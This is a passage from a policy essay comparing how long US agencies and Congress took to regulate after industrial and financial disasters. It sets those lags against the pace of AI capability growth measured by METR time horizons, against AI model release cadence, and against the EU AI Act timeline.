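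Fees on old equipment offset the advantage that an exemption gives it. Jacobsen and colleagues simulated the American car market over the 20 years from 2000 to compare several kinds of annual registration fee. Under existing fees, the owner of an 18-year-old car paid about $40 less a year than the owner of a four-year-old car, although the older car caused about $700 more in pollution damage.

In the simulation, charging each vehicle for the damage it caused produced the best results. Vehicles more than 20 years old would pay over $2,000 a year, and owners would scrap 90 percent of 25-year-old vehicles. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions would fall by more than 40 percent and nitrogen oxides by about a quarter. The net benefit to society would be $322 billion. Charging only new vehicles for the damage they would cause over their lifetimes would produce a net loss of $20 billion, because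 people would buy fewer new cars and keep their old ones.

The main objection is that poorer households tend to own older cars. The government could return the revenue to them, or use it to make newer, cleaner cars cheaper. A version that raised no net revenue still produced a benefit of about $230 billion. Paying owners to scrap old cars avoids charging them, but taxpayers bear the cost. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have led to lower emissions than the new-car standards alone.

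Regulators can also compensate owners without rewarding them for keeping old equipment. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide and required both old and new plants to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. Existing plants received some permits free, and Bialek and colleagues note that owners kept receiving them after a plant closed. But the permit market did not remove the advantage older plants had from the 1977 exemption, which the 2025 study found was still delaying retirements despite the many stricter policies that followed.

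Lawmakers could also make the standard for new equipment less strict in exchange for a shorter exemption. *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* (Revesz and Westfahl Kong, 2011) argues that they should set the standard and the exemption together, because a very strict standard achieves little if few companies build anything new. In the earlier machine example, halving the cost of the standard to $105 would cut the extra life of old machines from two years to about one. Each new machine would probably be less safe or less clean, so the exchange helps only if companies retire enough old machines sooner.

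## What made some responses faster than others

Long-lived equipment explains some of the slowest responses, but not all of them. The database of pilots' records required no new aircraft, yet full compliance came more than 15 years after the Colgan Air crash. The table compares eight cases, with each lag measured from the date in the first column. The rules column leaves out smaller rules, such as most of the 123 that agencies finished in the first two years of Dodd–Frank.

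| Triggering event | First stopgap | Statute (enactment lag) | First and last major rules (rule lags) | Last compliance date (compliance lag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide story, July 15, 1962 | FDA recovers remaining pills, summer 1962 | October 10, 1962 (87 days) | Drug trials, January 1963 (6 months) | Six proceedings on old drugs still open (over 64 years) |
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | Orders keeping similar plants shut, May 1979 (about 2 months) | None needed | Emergency planning, August 19, 1980 (17 months); fitness for duty, June 1989 (10 years 2 months) | After June 1989 (over 10 years) |
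| Bhopal, December 3, 1984 | EPA's voluntary program, 1985 | Right-to-know law, October 17, 1986 (1 year 10 months); Clean Air Act Amendments, November 15, 1990 (5 years 11 months) | OSHA's standard, February 24, 1992 (7 years 3 months); EPA's rule, June 20, 1996 (11 years 7 months) | June 21, 1999 (14 years 7 months) |
| Exxon Valdez, March 24, 1989 | None identified | August 18, 1990 (1 year 5 months) | Lightering equipment, August 5, 1994 (5 years 4 months); rule with no structural measures, January 10, 1997 (7 years 10 months) | January 1, 2015 (25 years 9 months) |
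| Lehman bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | Short-selling ban, September 19, 2008 (4 days) | July 21, 2010 (1 year 10 months) | Volcker rule, January 31, 2014 (5 years 4 months); pay rule unfinished | Volcker extensions, July 21, 2022 (13 years 10 months); none yet for pay |
| Colgan Air, February 12, 2009 | Voluntary "Call to Action", June 2009 (4 months) | August 1, 2010 (1 year 6 months) | Pilot rest, January 4, 2012 (2 years 11 months); records database, June 10, 2021 (12 years 4 months) | September 9, 2024 (15 years 7 months) |
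| Deepwater Horizon, April 20, 2010 | Drilling moratorium, May 28, 2010 (38 days) | None passed | Interim drilling rule, October 14, 2010 (177 days); well control, April 29, 2016 (6 years) | April 29, 2021 (11 years) |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Emergency directive, November 7, 2018 (9 days) | December 27, 2020 (2 years 2 months) | Safety management for manufacturers, April 26, 2024 (5 years 6 months) | After April 2024 (over 5 years 6 months) |

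Enactment lags varied least. Six of the disasters led to new statutes, and in each case Congress passed the first one between 87 days and 26 months after the event. Rule lags ranged from under six months to more than 12 years, and compliance lags varied even more. Most of the difference between fast and slow responses therefore arose after the president signed the law, or in cases where an agency needed no law.

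This pattern fits Birkland's idea that a disaster holds attention for a limited time. Five of the six first statutes came within two years, the period in which he looked for effects, and the sixth, the 2020 certification act, came within two years of the second MAX crash. But suddenness, which is part of his definition of a focusing event, doesn't distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones. Thalidomide had been injuring children for years before the Washington Post story, yet it led to the fastest statute in the table.

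### How long ordinary rules take

A rule may take seven years to follow a disaster because of something about the disaster, or because the agency takes that long over most rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work, usually a notice in the Federal Register, to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, three years and three months of that time came after OSHA had published its proposal. Officials and outside experts blamed the long timelines on added procedures, changing priorities and the strict review that courts apply to OSHA's standards.

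By this measure, OSHA's process safety standard was faster than usual. The agency publicly began work in October 1986 and finished in February 1992, five years and four months later. (GAO's chart gives 4.3 years, which doesn't match its own dates.) The final stage took 19 months, half the average. Part of the standard's long rule lag comes from the nearly two years between Bhopal and the start of formal work.

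Other agencies are faster on average. In 2009, GAO traced 16 randomly selected rules that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, counting from each agency's best estimate of when it had started work. The average was just over one year at the SEC, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the FDA. Rules with large economic effects did not consistently take longer than others. The agency averages are rough because each covers only four rules, and GAO warned that they do not represent all rules.

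These cases suggest that a disaster doesn't reliably speed up rulemaking. The EPA issued its chemical accident rule five years and seven months after the 1990 statute, almost exactly its average in the GAO sample. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, finished the pilot training rule three years and three months after the Airline Safety Act, also close to the department's average. The mentoring rule and the records database took about three times as long.

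Legal scholars have argued since the early 1990s that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies can no longer issue necessary rules in a reasonable time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of the proposal. Afterward it finished only about 40 percent that fast, though it completed 65 percent within a year and 90 percent within two. Fewer than 1 percent of all the rules took five years or more. The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period.

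The slowdown was therefore modest, and it may have had some benefit. In the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, the average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer public comments. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), an earlier study of all active agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, at least while a proposal was fairly new. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

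In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce replies that many people who know particular agencies well consider the slowdown a serious problem. The two sides are partly describing different things. Yackee and Yackee count only the time after the proposal, but in most of GAO's 16 cases the agency had spent at least as long before it. Their data also mix routine rules with contested ones, and safety rules after a disaster are seldom routine. Procedure probably explains why such rules take years, but it can't explain why the FAA needed 17 months for one rule and almost 11 years for another under the same statute.

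### Bills already drafted and powers already held

The fastest statutes began as bills written before the disaster, which may explain their speed. Kefauver had introduced his drug bill 15 months before the thalidomide story, and Copeland had spent four years on his before the 1937 poisonings. The Treasury, by contrast, did not publish a proposal for Dodd–Frank until nine months after Lehman's bankruptcy.

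An existing bill saves drafting time, but legislators can still take years to agree on it. Congress had been working on oil spill bills for 14 years, and Jones had introduced his eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. It still took 17 months to pass, only 23 days less than the Airline Safety Act. The Clean Air Act Amendments had been pending for most of the 1980s and passed almost six years after Bhopal. The disasters did not settle the existing disputes over these bills, which concerned state liability laws in the case of oil spills, and acid rain and smog in the case of the Clean Air Act.

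Early work helped agencies too. The FDA had proposed its trial rules before Kennedy signed the 1962 amendments, and the FAA was already working on pilot rest before Congress ordered a rule. Both rules came out quickly. But the FAA's new training requirements, proposed a month before the Colgan crash, took nearly five more years because airlines objected to the draft and the agency wrote another.

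Agencies could impose binding stopgaps quickly when they had existing powers they could readily use. The SEC, the FAA and the Interior Department each did so within 38 days, under authority Congress had already given them. OSHA had the power to issue emergency temporary standards after Bhopal, but GAO found that it issued none between 1983 and 2012 because the evidence its statute requires was hard to compile. The stopgap after Bhopal was the EPA's voluntary program. The scope of a power also matters, as the Colgan case shows, because the FAA's directives apply to aircraft and not to hiring.

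These powers did much less to speed up lasting rules. The NRC could have required fitness-for-duty programs from the day of the Three Mile Island accident but took ten years to do so. OSHA had been able to write a process safety standard since 1970. Strong powers may have made new legislation less likely, since the two disasters in the table without a statute are the ones where the agency could make most of the changes alone. Deepwater Horizon doesn't prove this, because the Senate dispute over liability is enough to explain why the bill failed.

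### Equipment and opposition

Most of the wait for double hulls came after the government had decided what to require, as would be expected if costly equipment were the main cause of delay. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act when only about 5 percent of the compliance lag after the Exxon Valdez spill had passed, and the phase-in took up the rest. For the well control rule, which required a second set of shear rams, about 55 percent of the lag came before publication. For the EPA's chemical rule and the pilot records database, 79 percent did. A shorter phase-in could have helped tanker safety a great deal, but it could have removed at most about a fifth of the delay for the chemical rule and the records database.

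During the longest lag in the table, pending hearings kept old drugs on sale. Equipment had nothing to do with this delay. Patients use up pills within weeks, so drugs have no long working life for a rule to cut short. The rule on bankers' pay, which has still not been issued, would not require any equipment either.

Whether opponents gained from delay may help explain why some responses were faster than others. Makers of old drugs and banks that wanted to keep their bonus plans gained from it, while oil companies with idle rigs and Boeing, after the grounding of the MAX, did not. Organized opposition can't by itself explain the difference in speed, because it was present in nearly every case. Drug makers, utilities, chemical companies, shipowners, banks, airlines and oil companies all resisted at least some of the measures after their industry's disaster.

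Opposition also seems to explain reversals better than first delays. A later administration weakened both the EPA's 2017 amendments on chemical accidents and the 2016 well control rule after they were published. Romano and Coffee disagree about whether such corrections improve crisis laws, but opponents can keep contesting a rule after it becomes final.

### Ordinary deadlines and automatic ones

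Congress often tries to hurry agencies by setting deadlines in statutes. In GAO's sample of OSHA standards, the nine with a timetable from Congress or a court took 55 months on average. The other 49 took about 100 months on average, based on the overall figures. Deadlines may also explain why health standards took about two years less than safety standards, although experts told GAO that health standards are harder to write. Six of the 23 health standards had timetables, compared with three of the 35 safety standards.

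This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a deadline alone, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine standards from some procedures, such as taking public comments, and chose which hazards would get a deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) used data from across federal agencies and found that deadlines generally speed up action, but only modestly. Agencies with deadlines also made more use of interim final rules, so some of the time saved came from skipping prior comment. *Agency Delay* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) puts the average gain at a few months and notes that several studies found agencies missed more deadlines than they met. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) reports that some required rules are never issued.

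*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) found that, under laws from 1995 to 2014, agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, especially if the law set a deadline. Legislators in the governing party want the rules in place before they lose power. Dodd–Frank and the Airline Safety Act both became law under unified government in the summer of 2010, but Republicans won the House that November. Agencies therefore wrote nearly all of the rules under divided government, so they may have finished more slowly.

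Some deadlines have automatic consequences if an agency misses them, which lawyers call hammer provisions. A 1984 hazardous waste law banned certain disposal methods if the EPA did not issue rules for them in time. A 1990 food labeling law made the FDA's proposed rules final if it missed its deadline. The Congressional Research Service considers such provisions fairly effective, but one case study found that agencies neglected other duties to meet the deadlines and had too little time for some scientific questions.

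The Colgan rules are the best test of what made some responses faster, because they all followed the same disaster and came from the same agency under the same statute. Only the flight-hour rule was backed by a requirement that would take effect even if the agency never issued the rule.

| FAA rule | How late | What would happen without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot rest | 5 months | Nothing |
| Flight-hour minimums | 11 months | Stricter certificate requirement applies with no exceptions |
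| Pilot training | 2 years 1 month | Nothing |
| Safety management | 2 years 5 months | Nothing |
| Mentoring and leadership | Over 6½ years | Nothing |

Only the rest rule was less late, and the FAA had begun work on it before the Act. The database had no deadline at first and came last, after the FAA had moved staff to the rules with deadlines. This suggests that deadlines partly shift delay from one rule to another. If so, GAO's comparison exaggerates their benefit for a second reason, since some of the other 49 standards may have been slower because the nine took priority.

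The other automatic dates had mixed results. Regulators published the Volcker rule a year and a half after the ban was due to take effect, far better than their record on bankers' pay. The alerting requirement in the 2020 certification act put the pressure on Boeing, whose planes were not yet approved, rather than on the FAA to write a rule, and Congress changed it two days after it took effect. An automatic consequence works only if Congress is willing to let it happen. The most reliable approach is a legal requirement that the agency doesn't have to finish, like those Congress set for new drugs in 1962 and new tankers in 1990.

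### Victims and second disasters

The FAA credited the Colgan victims' families for the records database, but that rule was the slowest of the six. The families may have kept the FAA from abandoning it, as the NRC once abandoned its fitness-for-duty proposal, but there is no sign that they sped it up. The quickest statute didn't depend on a large group of American victims either, since the FDA had identified only 17 cases of thalidomide injuries in the country. Bhopal is more consistent with the idea that victims' political influence speeds regulation. Its victims lived in India and couldn't vote in American elections, and the rules that would have protected people like them took more than a decade.

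Several decisions followed a second disaster. The FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, then grounded it three days after the second, in Ethiopia. OSHA proposed its chemical standard nine months after the Phillips explosion. New tanker spills in 1989 and 1990 sustained support for the oil bill. The FAA postponed its proposal for the pilot records database for years, then issued it 13 months after the Atlas Air crash.

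Chance would produce some of this, because the longer a regulator takes, the more likely another accident is to happen first. Suppose serious accidents in an industry occur at random, once every five years on average. The chance of at least one during a seven-year wait for a rule is 1 − e^(−7/5), or about 75 percent, even if accidents have no influence on the regulator. The chance of one in the nine months before any particular date is 1 − e^(−0.75/5), or about 14 percent. A second disaster shortly before a decision is therefore much better evidence of influence than one that fell somewhere in the interval. By this standard, the MAX grounding is the clearest case and Phillips is a fairly strong one. Close timing can still mislead, since the ARCO explosion came only 12 days before OSHA's proposal and had nothing to do with it.

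Some responses were also fast without a second disaster. The 1962 amendments and the interim drilling rule each came within six months of the original event.

### Disasters that led to no rule

All of these comparisons share a weakness. Most of the cases are well known because the government eventually acted, while disasters that produced no law tend to drop out because they have no enactment lag to average. Similarly, a medical trial that counted only the patients who had already died would underestimate how long people survive. Statisticians call a case with an unknown end "censored" and keep it in the data as having lasted at least until they stopped observing it.

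For the six disasters in the table that led to a statute, the first statute took about 18 months on average. Congress also tried to pass a drilling safety law after Deepwater Horizon, but it still had not done so by early December 2026, 16 years and 7 months later. If it had passed the law that month, the average for all seven disasters would be about three years and eight months. The true average must be longer, and it has no finite value if the law never passes. The median rises only from 20 to 22 months, so it is a better summary of cases like these.

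The choice of starting date can also hide failures. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, but about 14 years after the Argo Merchant spilled its oil off Nantucket in 1976. Congress would look much slower in a list of every large spill since 1976, each with its own lag, than in a list of only the spills that immediately preceded laws.

Studies of ordinary rulemaking have the same problem because they leave out unfinished rules. GAO's 58 OSHA standards are all ones that the agency completed. OSHA had also been working on standards for silica dust since 1997 and beryllium since 2000, and neither was complete when GAO reported in 2012. Yackee and Yackee left withdrawn proposals out of their timings because agencies seldom record when they abandon a proposal. About 12 percent of the Interior Department's proposals after 1975 never became final rules, so the department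 finished about 79 percent of all its proposals within two years, compared with 90 percent of those that became final rules.

Some responses end without an announcement. After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission recommended that the Interior Department change how it reviews the environmental effects of offshore drilling. The department began to examine its procedures in October 2011 and then took no further action. An environmental group later asked a court to make the department finish, but the court held that it could not because the law did not require the department to take that step.

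The cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Seven possible causes and eight disasters leave many combinations untested, and the causes often occur together. The MAX grounding, for example, followed a second crash, used an existing power and cost the manufacturer money until it complied. Comparing the Colgan rules with one another avoids some of these problems, but it covers only one agency and one statute. Nearly all the cases are American. The European directive on industrial accidents came six years after Seveso, and the ban on nudification apps applied eleven months after the Grok scandal, but two such different cases can't show whether European governments are generally faster.

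## Regulatory lags compared with the pace of AI releases and capabilities

Congress took between 87 days and 26 months to pass the first statute after each of the six disasters that led to one. Tankers and airliners changed little over such periods, but AI models change a great deal. The length of software task they can complete, a widely used measure of progress, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a law that took 22 months, as Dodd–Frank did, would pass after about six doublings. How much that matters depends on what the measure covers and what the law is meant to control.

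### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to the results:

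p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. p is one half when t equals h. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the model's own working time is usually several times shorter. The model's success rate at that length averages about 50% but varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

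In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people that long. The paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) had reported a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

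### The growth during a regulatory lag

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6) during a lag of L months. The table gives this growth factor for five past regulatory responses and shows how much it depends on the doubling time.

| Lag | Response that took about this long | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | 4.2 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1962 drug amendments | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
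| 6 months | Interim drilling rule after Deepwater Horizon | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 17 months | Oil Pollution Act | 26 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| 22 months | Dodd–Frank Act | 69 times | 38 times | 9 times |
| 26 months | Aircraft certification act after Lion Air | 149 times | 73 times | 13 times |

The 4.2-month column is based on the observed rise in the horizon, from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon started at 50 minutes, it doubled every four months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would imply 47-fold growth over those 20 months. The discrepancy is fairly small, because the two readings come from different sets of tasks and METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

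The seven-month column is the trend METR published in March 2025. Extrapolating it would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. Even the best available estimate of the pace therefore proved badly wrong in less time than Congress took to pass Dodd–Frank.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November reading was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though it was measured on harder tasks.

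At the current pace, the horizon doubles about every 110 days. Among the first statutes after those six disasters, only the 1962 drug amendments passed that quickly. But the SEC, the FAA and the Interior Department each imposed a stopgap within 38 days, during which the horizon would grow by only about 27 percent. Laws often set the longest delays themselves. The draft SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months after enactment, enough time for five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

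Extending the curve over a decade gives nonsense. Ten years of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by nearly 11 billion, so a model that now handles 27-hour tasks would handle tasks that take a person about 146 million years of full-time work, and no such tasks exist. The calculation becomes doubtful much sooner, since even 22 months of growth would give a horizon of about 11 working months. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve other people. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace an employee who has a manager, or one who works alone, and the tests can't show which.

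The same note points out that the horizon might grow even faster, since an AI that could do any intellectual work would arguably have an infinite horizon. In one forecasting model, changing the assumptions about that acceleration moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is therefore no meaningful way to estimate how much AI would progress in the 14 years that chemical plants had after Bhopal.

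### How reliable the measurements are

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates for long tasks are especially uncertain because paying people to do them is expensive. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

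ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend, and this possible bias remains untested.

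The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the trend before 2025 harder to interpret, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, which started from a horizon above 30 minutes.

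A more serious problem for regulators is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check, and AI companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

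Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used an index of benchmark scores to project METR-style time horizons at 80 percent reliability, then compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside the companies. For the same models, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's projection for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

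Those ratios compare company data with an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements, so Naam's method may explain some of the gap. They are still good evidence that the growth factors in the table overstate how fast AI is changing ordinary office work.

They are weaker evidence about danger, because a criminal may need only one success, while a company wants a model that succeeds nearly every time. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, ten independent attempts give it an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails, which made up about a third of those near GPT-5's horizon.

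### How often new models appear

In about nine months, from August 6, 2025 to May 8, 2026, METR added 14 models to its record of the models it has tested: six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two from Google and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is fewer than the number released, because METR skips some models. The dates are those of METR's results, which can come weeks after a release.

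In the eight months these entries cover, OpenAI's main series went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with a new model about every two months. Anthropic's pace was similar, and Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At OpenAI's rate, a company would release about eight new models in the time Congress took to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and about eleven in the time it took to pass Dodd–Frank.

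The number of releases is a poor measure of progress, since a company can release a slightly better model whenever it likes, but it matters more for a regulator that has to approve each one. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug. An AI company on a two-month schedule would have three newer models ready by the end of a review that long. Faster reviews seem possible, since METR typically needs one to two weeks or more to measure a model's time horizon, though a safety review would have to cover much more than that.

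### Whether the comparison is fair

Legislators can write rules for AI developers instead of for a specific model such as GPT-5, and these rules can stay relevant after current models become outdated. Comparing a law's progress with a model's overlooks this, because it assumes that the two become outdated together. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and this duty applies to their future models as well as their current ones. The FAA's safety management rule similarly applies to an airline whatever planes it buys. Such a rule can still become outdated if it depends on a technical threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but a later model might be dangerous with fewer.

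Software also avoids most of the delay that long-lived equipment caused in earlier cases. Most people use the leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change or withdraw a model for every user at once. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of export controls and restored them 19 days later. By contrast, some single-hull tankers kept operating for 24 years after Congress required double hulls on new ones. Because a developer can switch every copy of a hosted model to a compliant version in a day, a long phase-in would be harder to justify, though developers would still need time for testing and businesses that rely on a model might need time to replace it.

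Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. METR's list includes several of these models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A government can stop a company from distributing the weights but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. These copies resemble equipment permanently exempted from new rules, except that they don't wear out. Strict rules for hosted models might also lead some users to keep running old open ones, much as higher prices for new cars kept old cars on the road. That effect should be smaller if newer models are far better, because users would give up more by staying with an old one.

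The comparison also relies on the assumption that danger grows in proportion to the time horizon. METR similarly warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Danger depends on what a model can access as well as what it can do. The Anthropic model that submitted 20 visa applications in 2026 was filling in a public form, which takes a person minutes or hours. In a complex attack, however, a small improvement could matter enormously if it let a model finish the last step. A 26-fold longer horizon could therefore mean much less or much more than 26 times the danger.

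When Congress regulated oil tankers in 1990, 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, tankers were still the same kind of ship as the Exxon Valdez. An AI law that took as long to pass might apply to models that fail in ways nobody had seen when drafting began.

### The EU AI Act

Starting to legislate before a disaster doesn't guarantee a fast law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when no single AI disaster was forcing it to hurry.

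| Step | Date | Time from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 21, 2021 | – |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2, 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | August 2, 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New date for the first group of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
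| New date for the second group | August 2, 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI used for tasks such as screening job applicants and AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU postponed these duties in the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before most of them would have applied. If the new dates hold, the time from proposal to full application will be about the same as the time from Bhopal to OSHA's chemical standard.

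The original proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's success, the Parliament and the member states drafted a new chapter for them during negotiations. The Act's early start helped in an unexpected way, because the EU could add these rules to a bill already in progress. They began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, well before the rules for the uses the Commission had originally planned to regulate most strictly.

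Other governments reacted to ChatGPT faster. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to restrict it about four months after its release, and service resumed about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. China's rules on generative AI, which built on its earlier rules for algorithms and synthetic media, took effect eight and a half months after the release.

### Arguments about acting in advance

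Some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want governments to pass binding AI rules before a disaster. The main argument is that the first disaster could be very large and that, judging by other industries, a law is unlikely to follow quickly. Congress can regulate a technology without waiting for one famous accident. It passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, partly because aviation leaders wanted federal safety rules to win public confidence. But crashes were already frequent, so the law wasn't purely precautionary.

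The main difficulty for lawmakers is knowing what to require. SB 53 took effect before the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover it. Similarly, the drug bills drafted before the 1937 poisonings did not require proof that a new drug was safe.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, considers this difficulty a reason to rely on general law instead. Courts have long dealt with fraud, negligence and broken contracts without a separate statute for each technology. Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather enough information to write good detailed rules for a fast-moving field, that the largest companies will shape whatever rules emerge, and that slow procedures will keep bad rules in place. General principles have no list of covered technologies to update, so the 3.6-month doubling time does not make them outdated.

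California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of this approach because it needed no new statute. The decline in oil spills in the early 1990s also gives Dickinson some support, since higher liability was one likely cause, but Congress had to pass a statute to raise it.

General law has a larger weakness when the harm is severe or hard to reverse. A court usually awards compensation after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay more than its assets are worth. In 1937 the FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the maker had used the wrong word on the label. Dickinson is more persuasive about detailed technical rules than about broad duties. The general duty in the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, for instance, bound chemical plants years before the EPA finished its detailed rule. A comparable duty to keep AI agents out of other people's computers would not require regulators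 to predict the next model.

Congress could also grant standby powers now, so that an agency could halt a dangerous model without waiting for a new law. The strongest historical evidence for this option is on speed, since agencies that already had suitable powers acted in days or weeks. The draft SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both create such a power. It would be of little use without prompt incident reports, and officials could misuse it. Courts can check a hasty order, as they did with the 2010 drilling moratorium, but the export controls used against Anthropic are largely exempt from ordinary court review. A standby power would be safer if the agency had to publish its reasons, its orders expired after a fixed period, and companies could challenge them in court.

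A more modest option is to prepare bills and wait for a chance to pass them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several study the years after 1945, when the shock of the atomic bomb made governments seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. The most ambitious, the Baruch Plan, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. It failed amid growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, which saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A prepared proposal can thus be taken seriously after a shock and still fail if the underlying dispute remains, as the oil spill bills did for 14 years.

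Romano's criticism of crisis laws applies here too, because advocates may use a disaster to pass a bill that was written for a different problem. Drafters can reduce that risk by preparing the general parts of a bill in advance, such as the agency's powers, its budget and the penalties, and writing the specific safety requirements once investigators know what went wrong. Congress wrote the 1938 drug law in much this way, adding the new-drug section only after the poisonings.
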